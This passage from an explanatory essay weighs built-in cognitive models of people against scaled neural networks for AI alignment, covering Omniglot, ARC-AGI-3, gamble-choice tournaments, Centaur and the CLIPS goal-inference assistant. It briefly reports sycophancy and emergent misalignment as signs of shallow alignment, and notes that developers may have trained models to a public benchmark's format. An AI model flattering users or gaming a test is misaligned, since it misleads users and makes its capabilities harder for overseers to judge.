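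Each of these advantages depends on the model being roughly right and on the system using it. If β is too high, for instance, a person's slip could mislead the system faster than it would mislead one with no theory of people. People may also trust an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals more than they should, because it sounds like the explanations they give each other.

Thinking like people is also different from understanding them. The 2016 article was mainly about machines that learn as people do. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) turns to "thought partners", AI systems that work through problems together with a person. Such a partner most needs an accurate model of the person it works with. A machine could have one without resembling people in any other way, just as a vet can understand a dog. The alignment argument is therefore easier to defend than the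 claim that all intelligence should grow from human-like beginnings.

In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that cognitive science has so far had only a limited role in how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Two of the five organisers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Voudouris and colleagues call the alignment that current methods produce fragile and shallow, and cite sycophancy and emergent misalignment.

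Voudouris and colleagues' most concrete complaint is about human feedback. Psychologists have found that adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, that seeing an unrelated number can shift people's estimates towards it, and that people often stop looking once they find something good enough. Voudouris and colleagues say that these effects also distort the ratings used to train AI systems, and that researchers have rarely applied these findings to judgements of open-ended text. But they also describe human values as hidden, dependent on context and liable to change, partly through contact with AI itself. This is a problem for reward models, and equally for any cognitive model that represents a person as having one fixed goal.

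The organisers consider their field's limited role a missed opportunity. A proponent of scaling might take it as evidence that the field's approach isn't worth adopting, since companies have strong incentives to find cheaper and better methods and have mostly not chosen this one. It is weak evidence for either view, because companies also neglect methods that would help their users without making the product more capable.

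### Twenty characters and one example

Researchers have tested for years whether built-in structure lets machines learn from fewer examples. Much of the evidence comes from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets that Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum released in 2015. In its best-known test, a person or program sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else.

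Their own entry, Bayesian Program Learning, is the stroke-based program from the dispute with Botvinick and colleagues. Given a new image, it looks for the small drawing programs most likely to have produced it. It learns general facts about drawing from 30 background alphabets, using recordings of the pen's movement as well as the finished images. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed how networks had done in the first three years. People erred at most 4.5% of the time, the Bayesian program 3.3%, and a simple convolutional network 13.5%.

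By then, researchers had reported much better results for some networks, but often on an easier test that used characters from different alphabets and added training characters made by rotating the originals. When Lake and colleagues retrained one of the best, a prototypical network, on the original test, its error rate rose from 4.0% to 13.7%. When they also cut the background set to five alphabets, closer to what a person might know, the network's error rate more than doubled, while the Bayesian program's barely rose.

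*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) describes a network that compares the parts of two images using attention, the mechanism behind language models. Trained on 30 alphabets without rotated characters, the network beat both people and the Bayesian program. Its error fell to 0% when it could match all 20 test drawings at once, using the fact that each showed a different character. Trained on five alphabets, it did far worse until Polis and Ilin added rotated characters to the training data.

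| Error rate on the original test | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | not tested |
| Bayesian program | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Attention network | 2.5% | 21.0% |
| Attention network with rotated characters | 1.8% | 4.9% |

The program's lead on the standard version of the test lasted about six years. Its lead with little background experience lasted longer, but rotating the pictures nearly closed that gap too. People designed that step, and they also designed the network to compare parts, which Polis and Ilin credit for its success. Still, rotating pictures takes less knowledge than modeling pen strokes, which requires a theory of how people write.

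Recognition was only one of five Omniglot tasks. The Bayesian program could also draw new examples of a character it had seen once, and judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In 2019 Lake and colleagues knew of no network that had attempted all five. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) found that diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, came closer to human drawing than earlier kinds of network. A gap remained, and people relied on fewer and more localised features of the example than the models did.

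Lake has since become more optimistic about networks. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that many famous weaknesses of networks arose because nobody had trained them on the relevant skill. To teach a network to combine words in new ways, a researcher generates a long series of small exercises. In one, the researcher gives the network the meanings of "skip", "jump" and "jump twice", asks it for the meaning of "skip twice", and corrects its answer. The meanings change in the next exercise, so the network has to learn how to combine words rather than memorise what they meant before.

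Irie and Lake describe hand-crafted attempts to give networks such skills as often indirect or ineffective, and compare their own approach to the way deep learning replaced hand-written features for telling dogs from cats. This is a notable concession about method from Lake, who was first author of the 2016 article. He hasn't changed his mind about what the skills are, and a researcher still has to choose what the network practises. The best language models also still learn from trillions of words, while children learn from millions.

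### From Frostbite to ARC-AGI-3

The 2016 article's other test case was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A professional player had about two hours of practice. DeepMind's game-playing network had 924 hours, or about 38 days, and reached less than 10% of the professional's score. An improved version reached 83% with full training but less than 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. In an informal trial, Ullman and Tenenbaum watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, then matched or beat the professional's average within 20 minutes.

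Lake and colleagues were as interested in flexibility as in speed. A person who knows the game can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by just a little to avoid embarrassing them. The network would have needed retraining for either goal. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people bring years of experience to a new game and the network started with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said that this was their point. But a defender of scaling could take the same objection as a reason to give the network years of experience first.

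Developers have since done roughly that, and ARC-AGI-3 tests the result. The ARC Prize Foundation released this benchmark in March 2026. It puts an AI system into simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. People who had never seen the games solved all 135 between them, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score measures how efficiently a system learns as well as whether it wins. The score for each level is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divided by the number the system took, then squared. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%, and the score is capped at 100%.

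When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.37%. ARC Prize's revised April paper raised the top score to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. These low scores seemed to strongly support Lake and colleagues until Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra on 3 September.

The same page also gives Astra a score of 99.9%, but that score does not belong in the series because it comes from a different harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can carry over from one step to the next. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

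These features make a large difference even when the model stays the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with similar features. Comparing 99.9% with March's 0.50% would therefore credit the model with gains that came partly from better memory. The higher score is still legitimate. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, provided the developer reports them and their cost.

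Developers may also have trained for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the test's format became public. On a private set of puzzle games, its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller, and it did worse on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later. Even so, a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months makes it hard to argue that learned systems cannot pick up a new game from little experience.

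ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. Lake and colleagues said a machine would need causal, compositional models of the world, and Astra, a learned system, appears to build them without a cognitive scientist writing them in. This seems to support their account of what a machine needs while weakening the case for supplying it by hand.

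Hand-built help generalized poorly on the same benchmark. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built a harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But a harness made for one game is much narrower than a theory of how people form beliefs and goals, so this result is weak evidence against building in such a theory.

Sample efficiency can mean learning a new task from few examples or needing little experience in total. Networks now need few examples when a new task resembles something in their vast training, but they still need far more total experience than a person does. For an assistant getting to know a new user, the number of new examples matters more, because the network is already trained. Total experience matters where no large record exists, as with a rare disability, a small community's customs, or decisions that people have never had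 to make before. Built-in structure is most likely to help in those cases, if the structure is right.

### Where the two sides part

Omniglot and ARC-AGI-3, like chess, have a built-in definition of success. The disagreement over cognitive models in alignment depends on questions about people that neither test can settle.

Cognitive scientists expect their models to predict people's choices better when data are scarce and when the situation is new, while proponents of scaling expect networks trained on enough behaviour to predict better in both cases. The two sides also disagree about whether a system has to represent goals and beliefs explicitly to infer them from what people do and say, or whether a large language model already does this well enough.

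Even unlimited data on people's behaviour may not be enough to separate what they want from the mistakes they make. If so, every system needs some assumption about human error, and its designers can only choose whether to state it. An explicit model is also easy to read, but once it guides or describes a much larger network, someone has to show that the network works as the model implies.

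## Which approach predicts human choices better, and with how much data

Prediction is the best-measured part of this dispute, because researchers can score both kinds of model on the same people's choices. Most of the work concerns gambles, such as choosing between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4. The model predicts what share of people will take each option. A 2015 competition supplied 90 problems like this. A 2021 study used nearly 10,000, and a 2025 collection contains 10.7 million individual choices from 160 experiments of many kinds. The models' ranking changed as the data grew, but less neatly than the bitter lesson would suggest.

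### A few hundred problems

With little data, hand-built models were well ahead. In the 2015 competition, entrants trained their models on the 90 problems and then predicted people's choices on 60 new ones. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016) entered an early hybrid, described in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*. It gave a standard learning algorithm 16 features of each problem, most of them taken from a psychological model. The hybrid came 14th of 25. Every entry above it was a variant of the organisers' hand-built model, and every learning-based entry that used no behavioural theory finished below it.

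The organisers' model was BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"). It describes a person who favours the gamble with the higher expected value (its average payoff over many plays) but also runs a few quick mental simulations of each gamble. In each simulation, the person either draws outcomes at their true odds, treats all outcomes as equally likely, considers only whether each outcome is a gain or a loss, or assumes the worst.

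BEAST can account for people who choose a sure $3 over an 80% chance of $4, even though the gamble has the higher expected value, at $3.20. Three of its four simulations favour the sure $3. One treats the gamble's two outcomes, $4 and nothing, as equally likely, which makes the gamble worth only $2. Another compares how likely each option is to produce a gain, and the third compares their worst outcomes.

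*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a larger tournament called CPC18. Teams had 210 problems to train on and 60 to predict. The problems included 14 classic puzzles of decision research, in which people depart from textbook rationality. Some problems did not state the odds. People faced each problem repeatedly and, after the first few rounds, saw what their choices had paid. Forty-six teams registered, and the organisers received 20 models on time.

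They scored the models by "equivalent number of observations", which converts a model's accuracy into a number of people. Suppose that 60% of people would take a certain gamble. If 1 stands for taking it and 0 for refusing, a single person's choice has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The average of n people's choices then misses the true 60% by a squared error of 0.24/n, on average. A model that predicts 70% is off by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. The two errors are equal when n is 24:

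equivalent number of observations = variance of one person's choice / squared error of the model = 0.24 / 0.01 = 24

The model predicts choices as well as observing 24 people face the same problem would. CPC18 applied this comparison across all its test problems and repeated rounds, so its scores don't convert directly into percentage points.

A hybrid won with a score of 23.7. A purely behavioural model based on BEAST came second with 22.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2.

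The gap between first and second place in CPC18 could easily be chance. Fourteen submissions did not predict significantly worse than the winner, but the theory-free entry did. CPC18 is therefore good evidence that knowing some psychology helped, but weak evidence that machine learning added anything to it. It also tested only one theory-free entry, which may not have been strong. The organisers had published BEAST and a hybrid built on it as baselines before the deadline, so the other teams had good reason to start from those models.

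### How a theory becomes an input

The winning team took the published hybrid and replaced its learning algorithm with gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The trees receive the payoffs and odds that define a problem, 13 features that the hybrid's designers derived from BEAST's psychological mechanisms, and BEAST's prediction. They can learn to match BEAST's prediction in general and correct it where it is wrong on the training data. In practice the corrections were small, and the hybrid's predictions correlated with BEAST's at 0.963.

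In CPC18, removing either BEAST's finished prediction or its ingredients made the hybrid worse, so the finished prediction helped even though the algorithm already had the ingredients. By contrast, in a study that Plonsky and colleagues recall, expert pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease. A statistical formula that combined the characteristics the experts considered important predicted survival far better than the experts' own overall forecasts, and adding those forecasts did not always improve it.

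Some theories help much more than others. In one comparison, Plonsky and colleagues used only choices people made with stated odds and before any feedback. They trained on 182 problems and tested on 48, first using each theory alone and then giving its predictions to a learning algorithm.

| Theory | Equivalent number of observations, alone | As an input to a learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
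| Prospect theory with random noise | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

Prospect theory, the best known of these, is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice, in which losses count for more than equal gains and people misjudge probabilities. Learning improved on every theory, but even with it, none of the others matched BEAST alone. The comparison slightly favours BEAST, because Plonsky and colleagues had fitted it to more problems. Even so, a team that built in prospect theory would have got less than half the score. Because the theories differ this much, advice to build in some psychology is incomplete, and it took two tournaments to establish which theory predicts well.

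### Nearly 10,000 problems

Small datasets are a particular problem for learned models. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) explains that behavioural scientists typically develop their theories on a few hundred data points or fewer, and that a flexible network trained on so little is likely to fit the noise in people's choices. David Bourgin and the other members of the winning CPC18 team therefore pretrained a network on choices generated by a cognitive model, then continued training it on real ones. The cognitive model supplies a starting belief that enough data can override.

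In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) addressed the shortage of data by collecting people's choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They trained models on up to about 9,000 of these problems and tested them on the rest.

They also built several networks, each with a different theory's assumptions in its structure. In the classic theories, a gamble's value is a sum over its possible outcomes:

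value of a gamble = sum of u(payoff) × w(probability)

Here u is a curve that describes how much each payoff matters to the person. In expected utility theory, w leaves the probabilities unchanged, while in prospect theory it can distort them. Earlier theorists had proposed specific formulas for these curves, but Peterson and colleagues had a network learn the best-fitting shapes. The softmax rule then turned the values into choices. Their least constrained model was an ordinary network that received the numbers for both gambles and had no built-in theory.

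With only as much data as earlier studies had, the hand-built models tended to predict choices better, and BEAST was the most accurate of all. As Peterson and colleagues added data, the order reversed, and the unconstrained network became much more accurate than BEAST. With the full dataset, the network predicted the majority's choice on 84.8% of new problems, compared with 82.3% for prospect theory with learned curves and 81.4% for expected utility theory. None of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory.

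This is a small example of the bitter lesson, since models built on human knowledge predicted choices better while data were scarce but worse once there were more. However, a modern network with no constraints improved on expected utility theory, which dates from the 18th century, by only 3.4 percentage points. The largest single improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other one offered. This conflicts with the usual form of the softmax rule, in which each option has a fixed value of its own.

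Peterson and colleagues then used the network to develop a better theory. They found two main kinds of problem where it clearly beat the classic theories: those where every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, and those where a likely loss competes with high uncertainty. Their new model, called a mixture of theories, blends two utility curves and two probability curves in proportions that depend on the problem, and it treats the first kind of problem separately. It predicted choices on unseen problems as well as the unconstrained network did, and it needed less data.

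Peterson and colleagues suspect that psychologists' theories have been simple because their datasets were small. If so, better theories of choice will have to be more complex, which partly supports Sutton's view that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. But a mixture of four familiar curves is still simple enough to draw on one sheet of paper.

Research on two-player games has since followed the same sequence. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) covers more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games. A network trained on these decisions predicted people's moves better than the leading theories, and the researchers then modified it to make it interpretable.

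The network predicted choices better than BEAST, but not better than hybrids. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the journal version of the CPC18 paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) test the winning hybrid, BEAST-GB (GB for gradient boosting), on two large datasets. It predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted behaviour in unfamiliar experimental settings more accurately than using people's choices from other settings as the prediction.

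Four years after a network overtook BEAST, a hybrid containing BEAST was ahead. Sutton's history suggests that the built-in part should eventually stop helping, but for numerical gambles that had not happened by 2025. The group that developed BEAST produced this result. Gambles may also be an unusually favourable case for theory, because a few numbers describe the whole problem and scholars have worked on it for almost 300 years.

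### Gambles described in words

People rarely see choices described as payoffs and percentages. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) used 1,000 problems in which a language model had turned the numbers into descriptions. In one problem, the first option pays 1 for sure, and the second pays 5 with probability 0.23 and otherwise 2. The second always pays more, so nobody who sees the numbers has a reason to take the first. The verbal version describes the first option as consistent but unable to offer any surprisingly high reward, and the second as suited to risk-takers who want the excitement of a larger gain, so a cautious person who reads only the descriptions could reasonably take the first.

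Marantz and Plonsky trained on 900 of these problems and tested on 100. The best method, fine-tuning OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on people's choices, predicted the majority's choice 87% of the time, with a mean squared error of 0.0121. They also had a language model extract BEAST's features from each description, such as which option has the better worst case, and trained a predictor on those features. Its error was more than three times as high, at 0.0395. When they repeated the comparison with numerical gambles, the hybrid built on BEAST still beat the fine-tuned language model.

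Theory did not predict better here, although the earlier studies' reasoning suggests it should have with only 900 problems. GPT-4o had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including many discussions of risk. Whether a dataset is small depends on what the network has already learned, as Botvinick and colleagues argued about handwritten characters. BEAST also needs numbers, which the descriptions leave out.

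Marantz and Plonsky also tried Bourgin's remedy: they generated 20,000 numerical problems, labelled them with BEAST's predictions, and trained GPT-4o on them before the real data. The error went from 0.0121 to 0.0123, so BEAST's predictions didn't help. Real human choices on numerical gambles did, reducing the error to 0.0110. These differences are small and come from 100 test problems, but they give no sign that a large pretrained model gains from a hand-built prior on this task. An AI assistant will usually encounter its users' choices described in words, so this study may matter more for alignment than the tournaments.

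### Ten million choices

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the learned approach from gambles to psychology experiments in general. It is a foundation model of cognition, meaning a language model fine-tuned on human behaviour from many experiments to predict what people will do. Its base is Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and its training data, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people.

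Psych-101 presents each person's session as plain text. In one experiment, the text lists the shapes the person saw, the key they pressed for each, and the correct category. Centaur reads the session so far and predicts the next key press. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, by Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet, it predicted new participants' behaviour better than the cognitive models that psychologists had written for particular experiments, and it also generalised to unseen tasks. This is a strong result for scaling, because a single network outperformed many specialised models without a built-in theory of how memory or choice works.

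To test how much of this depended on size, Oh and Gobet trained 14 models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. Size hardly mattered for new participants in familiar experiments. A model needed about 3 billion parameters to match a reproduction of Centaur when its adapter (the small set of added weights that changes during fine-tuning) had the same capacity as Centaur's, but 0.6 billion were enough with a larger adapter. Every training run fitted on one graphics processor and took between 3 and 49 hours. At this scale, a university laboratory can afford the learned approach if it can use existing data on the choices of 60,000 people.

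Oh and Gobet scored each model by the probability it assigned to the choices people actually made. Before fine-tuning, their model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned those choices an average probability of 48% (a geometric mean across experiments). Fine-tuning raised this to 59%. A fine-tuned model 23 times larger reached 60%.

Model size did matter when Oh and Gobet tested models on kinds of task that were absent from the training data, using 18 experiments from Psych-201, a newer collection. The eight models they compared most closely had all scored between 58% and 60% on familiar experiments. On the new ones they scored between 36% and 45%, and the largest model in each family did best. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat an untuned model with 14 billion parameters, so fine-tuning on the old experiments did not make up for small size.

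Cognitive scientists expect explicit models to do well in new situations, but this test could not include any such models because nobody has published cognitive models for the Psych-201 experiments. It shows that larger networks transfer better than smaller ones, but not how well a good hand-built model would have done on the same test.

More data of the same kind would probably not help much. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the number of participants, the gain shrank. They kept all 160 experiments in every subset, so they did not measure how much a wider range of experiments would help, though they suspect it would help more.

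### The charge that these models take shortcuts

A high score doesn't show what a network based its predictions on. Someone who has pressed the left key five times in a row will often press it again, and a network could learn to predict such streaks without using any information about the task. In 2025, two teams (Xie and Zhu, and Liu and Ding) each looked at four experiments and reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the task instructions or left only the person's earlier choices.

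Oh and Gobet tested the charge on eight of their own models and 27 experiments. They removed information from the text step by step and measured how much of the model's advantage over random guessing remained.

| What the model could read | Share of its advantage over guessing |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The format and the choices, with generic words such as "a shape" in place of what the person saw and was told | −0.12 |
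| Only the person's earlier choices | −0.26 |

A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing. Masking what the person saw and the feedback they received accounted for 75.7% of the total fall from the first row to the last. On average, earlier choices alone were far from enough to predict behavior, although Oh and Gobet agree that they help a great deal in the two experiments where Xie and Zhu had found this.

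A further test shuffled the order of a person's earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets were independent of each other, so the order should make no difference, and the fine-tuned models' predictions barely changed. In another, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so the order should matter, and the predictions changed a good deal.

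These results count against the most basic criticism of the models, but they don't settle the matter for Centaur, because Oh and Gobet tested smaller models trained on the same data. The collapse may also be exaggerated, since text full of phrases like "a shape" is unlike anything in the training data and would probably confuse a model whatever it had learned. The result without instructions points the other way. The models kept 84% of their advantage, although a person who never heard the instructions would often be lost. This may be because the rest of the text usually reveals the task. Developers who want such a model to notice when a user's aim has changed should test for that separately.

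### Assistants are worse at this than the models they come from

Oh and Gobet fine-tuned raw language models rather than ones already trained as assistants. They cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, which found that post-training, the step that produces an assistant, makes models behave less like humans. This held across model families, sizes and training objectives.

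This finding is uncomfortable for alignment because developers also use post-training to make models follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The same training apparently makes models worse at predicting people. These goals can conflict because people make arithmetic mistakes and lose patience, and nobody wants an assistant that does the same. A developer who wants an assistant to anticipate its users' mistakes may therefore have to supply a separate predictor. This could be a small network like Oh and Gobet's or a cognitive model, and either would take little compute to run on familiar tasks.

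### Training on the theory first

*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) presents a more elaborate version of Bourgin's idea of pretraining on a theory. The method, called Bayesian distillation with behavioural tuning, first trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a Bayesian model, which is the distillation step, and then tunes the network on human behaviour.

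Their clearest example is the number game. People see a few numbers from 1 to 100 produced by a hidden computer program and judge which others it might produce. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, most would accept 20 and reject 53, because the program seems to produce multiples of 10. After seeing 60, 52, 57 and 55, most would accept 53 and reject 20.

Tenenbaum's Bayesian model of the game covers 5,084 possible rules, such as "even numbers", "multiples of 6" and "between 50 and 60". It gives each rule a prior probability and assumes that the program picks at random from the numbers its rule allows. A narrow rule that fits the numbers therefore gains probability over a broader one. If the program has produced 66 and 78, "even numbers" allows 50 numbers and "multiples of 6" only 16. The probability of those two numbers is (1/50)² under the first rule and (1/16)² under the second, which favours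 multiples of 6 by nearly ten to one. The model assigns a final probability of 0.53 to multiples of 6 and 0.05 to even numbers. Most people miss the multiples of 6 or find them less compelling.

In the first stage, Lake and colleagues use the Bayesian model to generate practice games for the network. For each game, they sample a rule from the model's prior and a few numbers that obey the rule, then have the network predict whether another number fits. After 100,000 games, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's. In the second stage, they train the network on people's answers for 178 sets of numbers, stopping when its predictions on a separate group of sets no longer improve. They then test it on 51 unseen sets.

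| Model of the number game | Correlation with people's answers | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with both stages | 0.81 | 0.153 |
| Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Network with the Bayesian stage only | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network with human data only | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Bayesian model with its probabilities refitted to human data | 0.78 | 0.166 |

The network with both stages did best on both measures. For 66 and 78, it had learned to give "even numbers" a probability of 0.46. The network without the Bayesian stage had the lowest correlation, but the original Bayesian model had the largest typical error. The Bayesian model was better than that network at ranking numbers by how likely people would find them but worse at predicting how many people would say yes, so quoting only the correlations makes the theory look better than it was.

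The bottom row suggests that most of the improvement came from fitting to human answers. Lake and colleagues refitted the Bayesian model to the same answers, which is possible for this model but not for most, and it nearly caught up with the hybrid. The refitted model needed 518,569 parameters. It is still Bayesian in its equations, but few of its parameters have a meaning that anyone could dispute.

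The Bayesian stage made a bigger difference in another case study, on logical rules such as "the largest blue object in the set". The correlation was 0.88 with both stages and 0.87 with the Bayesian stage alone, but only 0.57 for the network trained only on human data. In a classic task in which people sort shapes into two categories, a network tuned on data from one laboratory's study predicted the choices of participants in another laboratory's later study almost as well as a network tuned on the later study.

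These networks have 30 million parameters and start untrained, so they can learn a great deal from a theory. BEAST did not improve GPT-4o, which had already learned from people's writing. The tasks also differ, but these results suggest that a hand-built prior helps most when a network has no other source of knowledge about people. That role shrinks if developers build everything on large pretrained models, though it may remain important for behaviour that people seldom write about.

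### Theories written by machine

Psychologists can also use a network that predicts better than a theory to find where the theory falls short. People are partly unpredictable, so no model can score perfectly, and the best achievable score is called the noise ceiling. A theory that scores well below the ceiling has missed some regularity. Peterson and colleagues found their mixture of theories this way. Oh and Gobet report a similar use for the four-in-a-row network, which revealed systematic failures in a cognitive model of planning that nobody could have detected from the raw data. They recommend their own models for this purpose, but only for experiments like those in the training data. They do not regard these models as theories of cognition, because the models specify no mechanism.

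Language models can now also do the theorist's job of writing cognitive models. Oh and Gobet describe GeCCo (Rmus et al., 2025), in which a language model writes these models as executable code, without any fine-tuning on human behaviour. They report that the resulting programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best hand-written models. CogFunSearch is a similar method.

It is hard to say whether such results support the bitter lesson or contradict it. The method is close to what Sutton recommends, because a model trained at scale proposes the theories and the ones that best fit people's recorded choices are kept. More computation allows more attempts. The method gives no special treatment to psychologists' favourite ideas, except that the language model very likely learned those ideas from psychologists' papers.

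The method's results fit the lesson less well. If a short program with a few meaningful parameters can predict people as well as a network with 70 billion, then simple ways to think about the contents of minds exist, at least for the tasks tested. But experimenters design laboratory tasks to isolate one or two mental processes, so short programs are much more likely to work there than with somebody who wants help wording a difficult email. Researchers also required in advance that the answer be readable code, and nobody has shown that an unrestricted search would produce such code.

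Machines will probably write most cognitive models, as Sutton would expect, but the models will probably still be worth having.

### A forecast of choices is not a list of wishes

Even a model that reached the noise ceiling on every experiment would leave open how its predictions come about, a question Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) discuss in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. Psychologists design particular conditions of an experiment to separate rival theories, and a network can match people well on average while failing in those conditions. Shah and colleagues conclude that matching behaviour is not enough to show that a model works as people do.

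Predicting what people will choose is different from knowing what they value. When every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories includes a fixed probability that a person will choose the worse gamble. This is a sensible forecast because some people do choose it, through inattention or a misreading, though hardly any of them can have wanted less money. An assistant that chose for people by copying the forecast would sometimes pick the worse gamble for them, and a record of their choices, however long, does not identify which ones were mistakes.

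## Inferring goals and beliefs from what people do and say

To help someone, an assistant has to work out what they were trying to do, even when they went about it badly. It can usually use what they say as well as what they do. In 2024 and 2025, systems that combined a language model with an explicit model of the person inferred goals and beliefs much better than the same language models did alone. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and it is unclear how much of that advantage remains.

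### How CLIPS decides which key to fetch

CLIPS, the assistant that hands over the right red key, works in small worlds that its designers have fully described. In one, a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, a person wants one of four coloured gems, which are often behind locked doors. Each key opens doors of its own colour, and the assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors.

CLIPS starts by giving each gem the same probability. For each gem, it computes a joint plan for the person and itself, and it allows for a range of values of β because the person may follow the plan more or less closely.

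The model of speech uses the same plan. A speaker looks a few steps ahead, picks the actions worth mentioning, and turns a random few of them into a command such as "hand over key 2, which is red". Because the command is in a formal notation that no person would use, a language model estimates the probability that someone with that command in mind would say "Can you pass me the red key?" CLIPS adds up these probabilities over all the commands a plan could have produced.

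CLIPS then updates the gems' probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the person's latest action and words. It leaves its own moves out of the evidence, because an assistant that had so far stood still could otherwise treat its stillness as a sign that the person's goal required no help.

Finally, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the person asks it to unlock "the red door" when there are two red doors, and CLIPS estimates a 0.6 probability that they want the green gem and 0.4 that they want the blue one. Door 2 leads only to the green gem, while door 3 leads to both. To use made-up numbers, opening door 2 means 10 more steps if the person wants green and 30 if they want blue, while opening door 3 means 12 either way.

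Expected cost of door 2 = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18

Expected cost of door 3 = 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 12 = 12

CLIPS opens door 3, although door 2 would be a slightly quicker way to reach the more likely gem. It made the same safer choice in a test problem of this form.

### Gems and dinner tables

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the puzzle. They asked 100 people to say, for 15 problems each, which gems the person in the puzzle might want and how the robot should help. They also tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, and versions of CLIPS that used only the person's words or only their actions.

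| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Correlation with people's choice of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Random guessing among four gems would assign the true one a probability of 0.25, so GPT-4V and the actions-only version hardly improved on chance. CLIPS could not have reached 1.00 because the goal is ambiguous in some problems. CLIPS chose the right help more often than the average participant did.

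The other world was a simulated household with 25 problems. In one, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

GPT-4V's score is very weak evidence of how a 2026 model would perform, because GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each animation and predates the models that developers train to reason at length before answering. The comparison with the cut-down versions remains more relevant. It shows that words and actions together identify a goal better than either does alone, which should hold for any system able to combine them.

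The tests also favored CLIPS in some ways. The researchers chose what the person did and said. To measure how quickly the help got the person to the goal, they used a simulated person who followed a joint plan, much as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS also assumes that the person knows where everything is, so it cannot consider that someone might be walking towards a key that is no longer there, which is the kind of mistake an assistant most needs to notice.

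### Handing more of the work to the language model

CLIPS needs a person to list the possible goals in advance. Three methods from 2025 keep the inference but use a language model for more of the other work.

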